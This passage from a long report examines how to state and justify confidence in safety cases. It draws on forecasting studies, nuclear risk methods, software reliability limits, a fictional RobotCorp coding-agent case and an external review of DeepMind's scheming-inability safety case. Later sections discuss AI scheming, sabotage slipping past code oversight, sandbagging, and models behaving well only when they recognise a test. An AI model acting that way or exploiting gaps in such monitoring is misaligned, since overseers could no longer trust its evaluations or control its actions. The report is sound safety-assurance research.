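The made-up values also conflict. Barrett and colleagues begin with 60% confidence in detection given the evidence, and suppose that this would rise to 85% if the developer ruled out the doubt. But they give the doubt a 75% chance of being justified. These figures are consistent only if a developer who had confirmed that attacks can go undetected for weeks would still be about 52% confident that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day, which isn't believable.

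Barrett and colleagues chose the values only for illustration and deliberately left the doubts out of their starting figures. Still, the conflict shows that writing numbers down can make inconsistencies easier to notice. If a safety case instead called a claim "fairly likely" on one page and a fatal objection to it "quite likely" on another, readers might never notice that the two don't fit together.

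### Rankings in nuclear risk assessment

For decades, nuclear engineers have ranked the parts of a plant by their effect on risk. They model how equipment failures could combine to cause an accident, estimate how often each failure happens, and calculate "importance measures" for each component. Two of these measures compare the plant's current risk with its risk if the component never failed (risk reduction worth) or had already failed (risk achievement worth).

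An imaginary cooling system stops working if both of its pumps fail or if its single valve fails. Each pump fails once in 100 demands, the valve fails once in a million, and the failures are independent. The chance of losing cooling is about 101 in a million.

| Component | Chance of losing cooling if it never failed | Chance of losing cooling if it had already failed |
|---|---|---|
| Either pump | 1 in a million | About 1 in 100 |
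| Valve | 100 in a million | Certain |

A perfect pump would remove 99% of the risk, while a perfect valve would remove only 1%. Engineers who want to make the system safer should therefore work on the pumps, but they should also inspect the valve regularly because its failure would be disastrous.

Anyone writing a safety argument could use the same distinction. In the running example, detection has the most room for improvement, but the product falls to zero if any of the three subclaims is false. Strong evidence for the revision subclaim would therefore still be worth maintaining, for instance by repeating the timed exercises whenever the team changes.

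But rankings of nuclear plant components have a much better basis than rankings of claims. Engineers have operating records for pumps and valves, and the layout of the plant largely determines how their failures combine. For safety arguments, assessors mostly estimate the inputs, and researchers still disagree about the rules for combining them.

Nuclear engineers also have to allow for common causes of failure, such as a flood that disables both pumps. If a single fault disabled both pumps once in 1,000 demands, the imaginary system would lose cooling about 11 times as often. An analyst who left this fault out would rank the components but miss the largest source of risk.

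### Comparison with structured review

An assessor can only vary inputs that somebody has written down. If Barrett and colleagues had forgotten the side-claim that there are no delays between detection, revision and removal, the total would have risen from 17.4% to 21.8%, and a tornado graph would have had no bar for delays. People searching for defeaters can miss things too, but they might ask about delays because their method is to look for what the argument leaves out.

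No controlled study appears to have tested whether assessors find more flaws with sensitivity analysis than with structured review. Diemert lists five earlier studies of people who work with assurance cases, published between 2008 and 2022. All five used interviews or questionnaires, partly because researchers have difficulty getting access to complete cases. None of the demonstrations of sensitivity analysis reports a flaw that engineers found in a real system this way. At least one practitioner has described a team using defeaters to find new problems in its existing safety cases, but there was no comparison group.

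Researchers could settle much of the question with an experiment. They would take several safety arguments and plant known flaws in them, such as a worthless test, a missing hazard, and two tests that relied on the same faulty equipment. They would then randomly assign engineers to use sensitivity analysis, a search for defeaters, or an ordinary review, and count the flaws each group found.

Every group should have the same amount of time, because preparing a sensitivity analysis takes many hours that a reviewer could otherwise spend reading the evidence. Diemert estimates that an assessor would need 14 to 18 hours to supply the inputs for a Bayesian network covering an argument with 357 claims and pieces of evidence. The estimate allows five minutes for each piece of evidence, which is a guess and would be far too short for anything complicated.

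Software researchers have run similar experiments on requirements documents, with both professionals and students. Reviewers who worked through scenarios found more faults than those who used checklists, who did no better than reviewers with no method.

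## Whether numbers mislead the people who decide

When engineers have finished looking for flaws in a safety case, they have to tell somebody else how much doubt remains, often an executive or regulator who hasn't read the whole argument. Critics worry that a percentage will mislead such a reader by being more exact than the evidence warrants, a problem known as spurious precision.

With the seven-day claim, for example, the made-up inputs from Barrett and colleagues produce an overall confidence of 17.4%. If each of the seven inputs could be five percentage points too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 11% to 27%, so the 4 in 17.4% is meaningless and the 7 nearly so.

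Critics of numerical confidence make two separate complaints. One is that assessors can't judge probabilities as finely as their figures suggest, which researchers can test by comparing the figures with outcomes. The other is that readers trust a figure more than the same judgement in words, which researchers can test only by studying readers. Either complaint could be right without the other. For example, readers may well be suspicious of a badly founded figure of 17.4%.

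### How finely people can judge probabilities

A standard textbook on intelligence analysis asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. If nothing does, analysts lose no accuracy by calling both "likely". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. In the data, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

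The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and scored it again. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%. If the finer distinctions had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores. The table shows how much worse the average scores became.

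| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, narrower near 0% and 100% (the US intelligence scale of 2015) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three of equal width | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two of equal width | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their scores were so close to zero that even a small increase was a large percentage. Their median loss was 55% with three categories and 10% with seven equal ones. Still, their exact figures clearly contained information, and the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories. Working in a team and an hour of training each helped people make finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

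A developer who reports only "low", "medium" or "high" confidence may be discarding useful information. But for most forecasters in the study, seven well-chosen categories did almost as well as exact percentages. The study is therefore good evidence against using very coarse labels, but much weaker evidence for writing "83%" instead of "80%".

Safety cases also need figures near the top of the scale, where the results are mixed. The highest of the seven equal categories runs from 86% to 100%, and rounding changed every forecast in it to 93%. Superforecasters' scores worsened by a median of 32%. For forecasters as a whole, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the median score got slightly better. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. On a typical question, then, people who were nearly certain would have done about as well, or better,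 by saying 93%.

The study also cannot show whether anyone can tell 99% from 99.9%. If the right figure is 99.9% and a forecaster says 99%, the forecaster's Brier score worsens by less than 0.0001 on average, compared with an average score of 0.153 in the tournament. In a safety case, however, the same mistake makes the doubt ten times too large and could make the estimate of the overall risk almost ten times too high.

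The tournament differed from a safety assessment in other ways. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and judges could settle every question, whereas a safety case may depend on what managers would do in an emergency that never comes. The forecasters also judged each event directly, while an overall confidence figure combines many judgements and their errors. Some safety claims concern present facts, such as whether staff can shut down a system today, and these may be easier to judge. Friedman and colleagues expected people to judge present facts more finely than future events, but had no data to check this.

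A developer that scores its assessors' predictions about drills and audits could run the same test by rounding those predictions to see when the scores get worse. With enough records, this would show how much precision its team can justify, at least on questions that a drill or audit can answer.

### What readers take words to mean

Words avoid false exactness, but readers often misunderstand them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives such words fixed meanings in its reports. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" means above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

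Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the scientists had in mind, and the lowest and highest values it could have. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the official definitions at any time.

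Only 3% of people in the group without definitions gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 6% in the group with definitions. This is a strict test, since anyone who thought "very likely" meant 85% to 95% would fail it. But about half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely *above* 10%, which is plainly a misreading. People's best estimates also erred consistently towards 50%.

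For a safety claim, this error is at least cautious, because a reader told that a claim is "very likely" true will tend to believe it less than the writer does. But it makes words a poor way to communicate high confidence. Two developers, one with good reason to be 99% confident and another who is 91% confident, could both write "very likely", and many readers would understand something lower than either figure.

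Budescu and colleagues proposed printing the numerical range beside the word every time. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a later study of about 10,000 people in 24 countries, in which 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended. Adding the numbers raised this to 40%, so most people still misread the terms. Changing the scales also helped. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from evidence of what people take each term to mean, and readers understood them better than the scales that the IPCC and the American and British intelligence services were using.

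### Whether a number carries too much authority

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports a direct test of whether numbers make decision-makers overconfident. In the study, 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 1,458 people recruited online read fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Some saw the probabilities in words and others saw percentages. If percentages make people overconfident, those who saw them should have been more willing to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

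The researchers found the opposite. Online participants' support for acting was 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale with percentages than with words. Among the 199 officials who read only the hostage proposal, support averaged 4.5 with percentages and 5.3 with words, and willingness to wait averaged 4.1 with percentages and 3.1 with words. Among the other 208 officials, support was only 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

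The researchers think these results "roundly contradict" the idea that numbers create an illusion of rigour. The evidence is weaker than that, because both versions of the hostage proposal told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. An executive who sees "95%" in a summary may not get that warning.

The words and percentages may also have meant different things. In the hostage proposal, one group read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, while the other read that there was a 35% chance it would. The same paper cites a review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The group with percentages may have been more cautious simply because its raid sounded more dangerous. The experiment is still good evidence that percentages with a clear warning don't make people reckless.

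Numbers had a worse effect on the people who produced them. In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities for 35 questions about world affairs, using either percentages or a scale of seven verbal terms. Their answers were more extreme and less accurate when they used percentages. The officials' scores were 14% worse with percentages, or 6% worse when the words were converted to numbers in another way. Most of the difference came from the least accurate people, and the better half of each sample did about equally well with either format.

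An assessor who wants to express a little doubt may start at 100% and come down to 95%, while someone who chooses "very likely" from a list commits to a much broader range. Using a percentage may therefore make the assessor too sure, which in turn misleads the reader. Brief training seems to reduce overconfidence. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

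### The Bay of Pigs and *Challenger*

Bloomfield and Rushby use two American disasters to illustrate the opposite dangers of vague words and unfounded numbers. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the US armed forces, assessed a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, they put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". Friedman and colleagues write in their forecasting study that the report's author, General David Gray, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were good. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed within days.

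The case shows that a vague phrase can make a discouraging judgement sound encouraging, even when the writer doesn't mean to deceive. It doesn't show that 30% was an accurate estimate, or that Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion after seeing it. The Joint Chiefs were assessing an early version of the plan, before the planners moved the landing site. Part of the story also comes from Gray's memories 16 years later, and he may have found a misunderstanding easier to accept than a bad plan.

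The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Engineers estimated about one flight in 100, while managers gave figures as low as one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. *Challenger* was on the programme's 25th flight. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, when the programme ended in 2011.

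The managers' figure was absurd, but the engineers also gave a figure, and theirs was roughly right. Using numbers made the disagreement obvious. If the managers had called the shuttle "very safe" and the engineers "fairly safe", Feynman might not have realised that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

Relying on numbers may also have done harm by making it easier to dismiss a concern that nobody had quantified. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters argued that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that he was asked to quantify his concern and couldn't, because he didn't have the data. An organisation that takes a doubt seriously only when it comes with a figure will tend to ignore new problems, for which there is usually the least data. In the running example,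 the doubt about whether managers would order a shutdown could be ignored for the same reason.

The *Challenger* case can't show how much the figure of one in 100,000 influenced the decision to launch, because the argument that night was about seals and temperature. The two cases also can't show which danger is more common, because people remember them for ending in disaster, and nobody counts the vague phrases and unfounded figures that did no harm.

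### Ways of presenting the doubt

One remedy is to give a range instead of a single figure. Experiments with the public suggest that this would not make developers look incompetent, as they might fear. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

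Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and made no measurable difference to trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate didn't significantly affect trust in the number or its source.

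*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Expressing the uncertainty in a Covid-19 statistic as a range lowered trust in it by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and expressing it in a vague sentence lowered trust by 0.26.

The results are less reassuring about whether ranges prevent spurious precision. People may keep trusting the number because they take little notice of the range. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the uncertainty made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Kerr and colleagues showed some British participants a forecast of 591 Covid deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081. Those participants thought the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only the 591 did.

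An executive might react much the same way to "90% (85–95%)" and "90% (50–99%)". Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers without context can't tell whether a range is wide. A developer could provide that context by explaining whether the decision would change if the true value were at the bottom of the range. The range also has to reflect the real uncertainty, and experts often make theirs too narrow.

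These participants weren't making decisions, and their figures came from official reports and scientific models, not from a company that wanted to launch a product. People also react differently to ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as the opposite.

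Rounding is simpler, but developers should round the chance of being wrong rather than the confidence. To the nearest whole percentage point, 99.6% and 99.96% confidence both become 100%, although the first leaves ten times the chance of being wrong. Writing "about one chance in 250 of being wrong" and "about one in 2,500" keeps the difference visible. If the assessors can't justify that much precision, they could round the chance to the nearest power of ten.

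Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance that a claim is false, because executives might accept more risk when they read "90% confident" than when they read "a 10% chance that this claim is false". Patients, for example, are more willing to accept a treatment when they hear that it has a 90% chance of no side effects than when they hear that it has a 10% chance of side effects.

A figure also needs an explanation of where it came from. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from how confident analysts are in reaching it. Someone can be very sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In a safety case, "80% confidence" might come from hundreds of realistic tests or from one engineer's guess, and an executive would have much more reason to ask for further work if it came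 from the guess. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the evaluator should also state in writing what evidence could disprove the claim.

One proposal is to show executives with little technical background a chart of the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. A safety case that passed all the checks in Assurance 2.0 would do well on the first three. In the example given, the numerical confidence is still low, and the chart's proponents expect this to make the executive ask questions. It might, but an executive under pressure to launch could just as easily focus on the three good results.

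They also suggest using a curve to show how likely different amounts of harm are, although they acknowledge that their own analysis couldn't produce one. A smooth curve based on guesses could look even more precise than a single percentage.

Barrett and colleagues haven't tested these displays. They recommend a randomised trial with the intended audience and feedback rounds without the designers. Such a trial should measure decisions as well as understanding. Researchers could give executives several safety cases, some with a serious flaw, and see which display leads them to reject the flawed ones most often.

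The last remedy is to keep the figure out of the rule for accepting a system, as both Barrett and colleagues and Bloomfield and Rushby prefer. This avoids choosing a threshold that few techniques can justify. It also gives staff less reason to adjust their estimates until the total is high enough.

An executive who sees the figure may still give it too much weight, whatever the official rule. The developer could prevent this by leaving the figure out of the summary, but then the executive might, like Kennedy, read an encouraging phrase while the experts privately believed something else. It would be safer to show the figure with its reasons and require the engineers to explain a low figure before the system goes into service. The figure may be low because the method of calculation is too pessimistic, or because the engineers have a serious unresolved doubt.

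## How much confidence the evidence about AI systems can support

A developer may be unable to justify high confidence in an AI system, however carefully its engineers combine and present the evidence. One reason is that an argument as a whole is convincing only if each part leaves very little doubt.

Barrett and colleagues worked this out for the seven-day claim, with a target of 95% confidence overall. Their calculation has seven inputs: two each for detection, revision and removal, and one for the absence of delays between them. If any one input were exactly 95%, the other six would have to be certain, so Barrett and colleagues gave all seven the same value, p, and solved for it under two rules:

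Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

Both rules require about 99.3% confidence in every input. The first divides 5% of doubt equally among seven inputs, or about 0.7% each. The second gives almost the same answer because two inputs are rarely both wrong when the doubts are this small. The choice of rule matters much more for weak arguments than for strong ones.

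The made-up inputs in the running example ranged from 60% to 90%, well below 99.3%. Under the formula that gave a probability of 0.667 after one successful drill, staff would have to complete 138 successful drills in a row before the probability of success in the next one reached 99.3%. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of the cyber safety case. An argument with 50 necessary inputs would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and Barrett and colleagues point out that even 95% may be too low when the possible harm is severe.

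They also caution that the result applies only to arguments in which every part is necessary. A developer with several different arguments for the same claim could need less confidence in each. If the failures of two arguments were independent, about 91.5% confidence in each would leave only 0.7% doubt about the claim. A developer could also make the claim more modest by stating a probability in it, as nuclear engineers do.

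### Testing a claim that contains a probability

Suppose the claim is that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate at which a perfect record would be a one-in-20 stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 100, and after 30,000 it is about one in 10,000. If some trials fail, the tester needs more trials to support the same bound.

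| Claimed limit | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A 95% upper bound means that a system at or above the limit would pass a test of this length at most one time in 20. That is not quite the same as 95% confidence in the claim, which also depends on what the assessor believed about the system before the test. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would end up almost exactly 95% confident, while one with good reason to expect trouble would end up less confident.

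Modest claims require a manageable amount of evidence. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that would let a language model handle billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures, such as revealing private account details, was below 2.5% of conversations. About 120 representative conversations without a serious failure would meet this hypothetical threshold.

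### A one-in-10,000 claim about a deployment

The RobotCorp safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has a much more ambitious target. RobotCorp is a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write some of the software for its robots, which share a workspace with people. The top claim is that the agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products made with the agent.

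The team divided this allowance among the possible causes, giving half (one in 20,000) to harm involving human malice and one in 40,000 each to mistakes and scheming by the AI. The team hadn't yet divided the scheming allowance between harm through the robots' code and direct attacks on the company's own systems, but the draft sets a limit of one in 40,000 for harm through the code alone, which leaves nothing for direct attacks.

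In this claim, one trial is a three-month deployment. To support the claim by observation alone, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 such deployments without unacceptable harm, which would take it 7,500 years. Thirty thousand similar companies could run the trials at the same time, but they would know the results only at the end of their products' lives.

Counting individual tasks doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 code changes in three months. To keep the total risk below one in 10,000, the average risk of unacceptable harm per change must be below about one in 100 million. Showing this takes 300 million harmless changes, as many as 30,000 deployments would produce. The changes must also be independent, but the RobotCorp team assumes that a scheming agent could spread one exploit across many changes.

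Testing the safeguards is more practical. RobotCorp plans to use code oversight to catch harmful changes before they reach the product, and physical limits on the robots that work regardless of what the code does. If the agent attempts sabotage once, and each safeguard independently misses one attempt in 200, the chance of harm is one in 40,000. The company could support both miss rates as upper bounds by testing each safeguard on 600 planted attempts without a miss. This would give at least 95% confidence in each bound, and about 90% or more that both hold.

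That reduces the work from thousands of years to 1,200 tests, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Engineers have tried a similar approach in software, where separate teams write versions of the same program so that one version can compensate for another's faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that experiments found much less benefit than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Similarly, sabotage subtle enough to pass a code review might also stay within a robot's physical limits. Planted attempts also may not resemble what the AI would do.

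The RobotCorp team lists the lack of a derivation for the one-in-10,000 target as an open problem. It had not gathered the evidence for the new controls, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on them. A numerical target can help at that stage by showing how good the controls would need to be.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini studied the same problem in aircraft software, where the best-known requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

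They considered an observer with no earlier opinion about a program, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Once the program has lasted 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million. It would have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours only after the observer had seen it run for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total hours needed.

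An observer who starts with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and there is time for only 1,000 hours of tests. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the observer essentially has to believe that it does before the tests begin.

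A good record with earlier products could justify some of that belief, though less than developers might hope. If a method has produced five successful systems in five attempts, the formula used above for drills gives an 86% probability that the next one will succeed. That figure assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a developer is trying to make each model more capable than the last.

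Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, debugging increased the expected time to the next failure from 289 units to 1,054. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364, so an improvement of less than fourfold took nearly 12 times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a fresh run without failures after each fix. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model to remove a known behaviour.

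The limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody can afford. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000, although engineers sometimes cite them for one. Cheaper computers have made it possible to run far more simulated tests than in 1993, but this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the testing equipment works and whether the testers can recognise a failure.

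Suppose reviewers start out evenly split on whether a system has a dangerous fault, and think there is a 2% chance that the tests can't detect it. If the system then passes every test, their confidence can approach 98% but not exceed it, however many tests they run. This limit is below the 99.3% confidence required for each input in the seven-day example.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but another part states that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini think it is useful to discover that the evidence supports only limited confidence, because the people responsible can then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

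### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials represent real use and are independent of each other. For a language model, according to Zhao, this would require the tester to know which tasks users bring and how often, run the same version of the service that users will get, and judge correctly whether each answer is a failure. Anything that carries over between conversations, such as the model's memory, must also be part of the test or be reset between trials.

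A model's overall accuracy can vary widely between users because they give it different mixes of tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine out of ten of a user's questions were like the first set and the rest were like the second, the model would be right about 87% of the time, compared with about 73% for a user whose questions were split evenly between the two.

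Developers often test AI systems on deliberately difficult tasks, which is a good way to find faults but doesn't show how often users will encounter them. Testers can correct for this if they know how common each kind of task is. Suppose every dangerous failure occurs in a particular 1% of tasks. Testing only those tasks 300 times without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in 100 on them, and so at most one in 10,000 across all use. This takes a hundredth as many tests as using ordinary tasks, but the calculation fails if some dangerous tasks lie outside the chosen 1%, and nobody can rule that out for a new model.

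A large test provides less evidence when its conversations are not independent. Conversations may rely on the same retrieved document or come from the same user, so one underlying fault can affect many of them. Suppose a tester runs 30,000 conversations in groups of 100, and the correlation between failures within a group is 0.1. Under a standard correction for grouped data, these conversations are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly one in 900 instead of one in 10,000.

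The model may also change before the developer has finished collecting evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a company whose product relies on another company's model may not control when that model is updated. Even without an update, users may discover abilities that the developer didn't find. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep revising a safety case as they learn more about the system.

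In the RobotCorp case, the agent loses its permission to merge code after any change to its model, supporting software or access rights, and can only propose code changes until the updated agent passes a new validation. This is a sensible precaution, but the top claim covers all updates over the three months, so the company would need enough evidence for each version. Results for an older version are still some evidence about the new one if the change is small, but somebody has to judge how much.

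If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its good results show little about what it will do at other times. Suppose it recognises 99% of 30,000 tests. Only the remaining 300 would show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and a perfect record on those would support an upper limit of about one in 100 on its failure rate. The tester usually wouldn't know which 300 they were, or even that there were so few. Larger test sets don't solve this problem unless they are also more realistic.

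### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

The safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, shows how these problems affect an assessment. The company argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming. To do so, the model would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on, and the ability to act covertly as well as the most skilled humans. The company argued from its evaluations that the model did not have both.

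In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case and wrote down their concerns separately, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Then they checked its scope and logic, worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counterarguments. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

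A confidence figure would have had little meaning because the safety case's claim was unclear. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

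They then questioned whether an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes after an error in new code. Both incidents happened because one bad change got through ordinary checks, without any deception.

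The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection, since a scheming AI might do similar damage with a change that looks like an honest mistake. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it supports the point less directly.

The reviewers weighed the evaluations by asking whether the results were more likely if the model lacked the relevant ability than if it had it. They answered with five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers, explaining that the probabilities would be highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise calculation also wouldn't have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use.

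One assessment found moderate confirmation that the model didn't reliably show the tested abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, and only weak confirmation that it lacked them in deployment. Some tasks overlapped, so the number of tests overstated the amount of evidence. Google DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

A hypothetical example shows why weak confirmation isn't enough for a high-stakes claim. Suppose the observed results have a 90% chance of occurring if a model lacks an ability, and a 45% chance if it has the ability but doesn't reveal it. The results are twice as likely if the ability is missing, so a reviewer who started with even odds would become 67% confident of that. For the reviewer to become 99.3% confident, the results would have to be about 140 times as likely if the ability is missing.

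The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine the evaluations from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". The team didn't assess confidence in the top claim because the argument still had unanswered defeaters. Google DeepMind had identified some of these and expected the case to hold in the near future, but it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

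The reviewers judged the document as a basis for deployment, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or had written it only as research. A research paper can reasonably leave gaps that would be unacceptable in a document used to justify deployment. The reviewers praised the company for explaining its argument and its weaknesses more openly than most, and noted that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. Information that Google DeepMind hadn't published might have answered some of their objections.

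The RobotCorp team, which includes two of the reviewers, thinks inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. It cites a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which the agent showed stealth and situational awareness. If inability arguments stop working, developers will have to rely more on evidence about safeguards, or on evidence that the model isn't disposed to cause harm.

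### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers mostly describe the risk in words or capability levels. Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. It also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below one of these, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level. This assumption concerned the reviewers because developers are trying to improve some of the same abilities, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful.

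Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk described the overall risk as very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside research organisation, reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no numerical limit on the probability of such harm, and instead requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

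Neither the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to state its confidence in a safety argument as a probability. Under the Code, developers are expected to estimate the probability and severity of serious risks, but they can use numbers, words or a mixture. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which isn't a numerical standard.

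Companies and lawmakers have put numbers on harm before probability, which makes sense because they can decide what counts as a catastrophe without data but need evidence to say how likely one is. The drawback is that phrases such as "very low" are vague. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask developers for an assessment of confidence. Failing that, they recommend asking for a list of the parts of the argument the developers consider weakest, which a developer could provide today.

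### Quantitative models of AI risk

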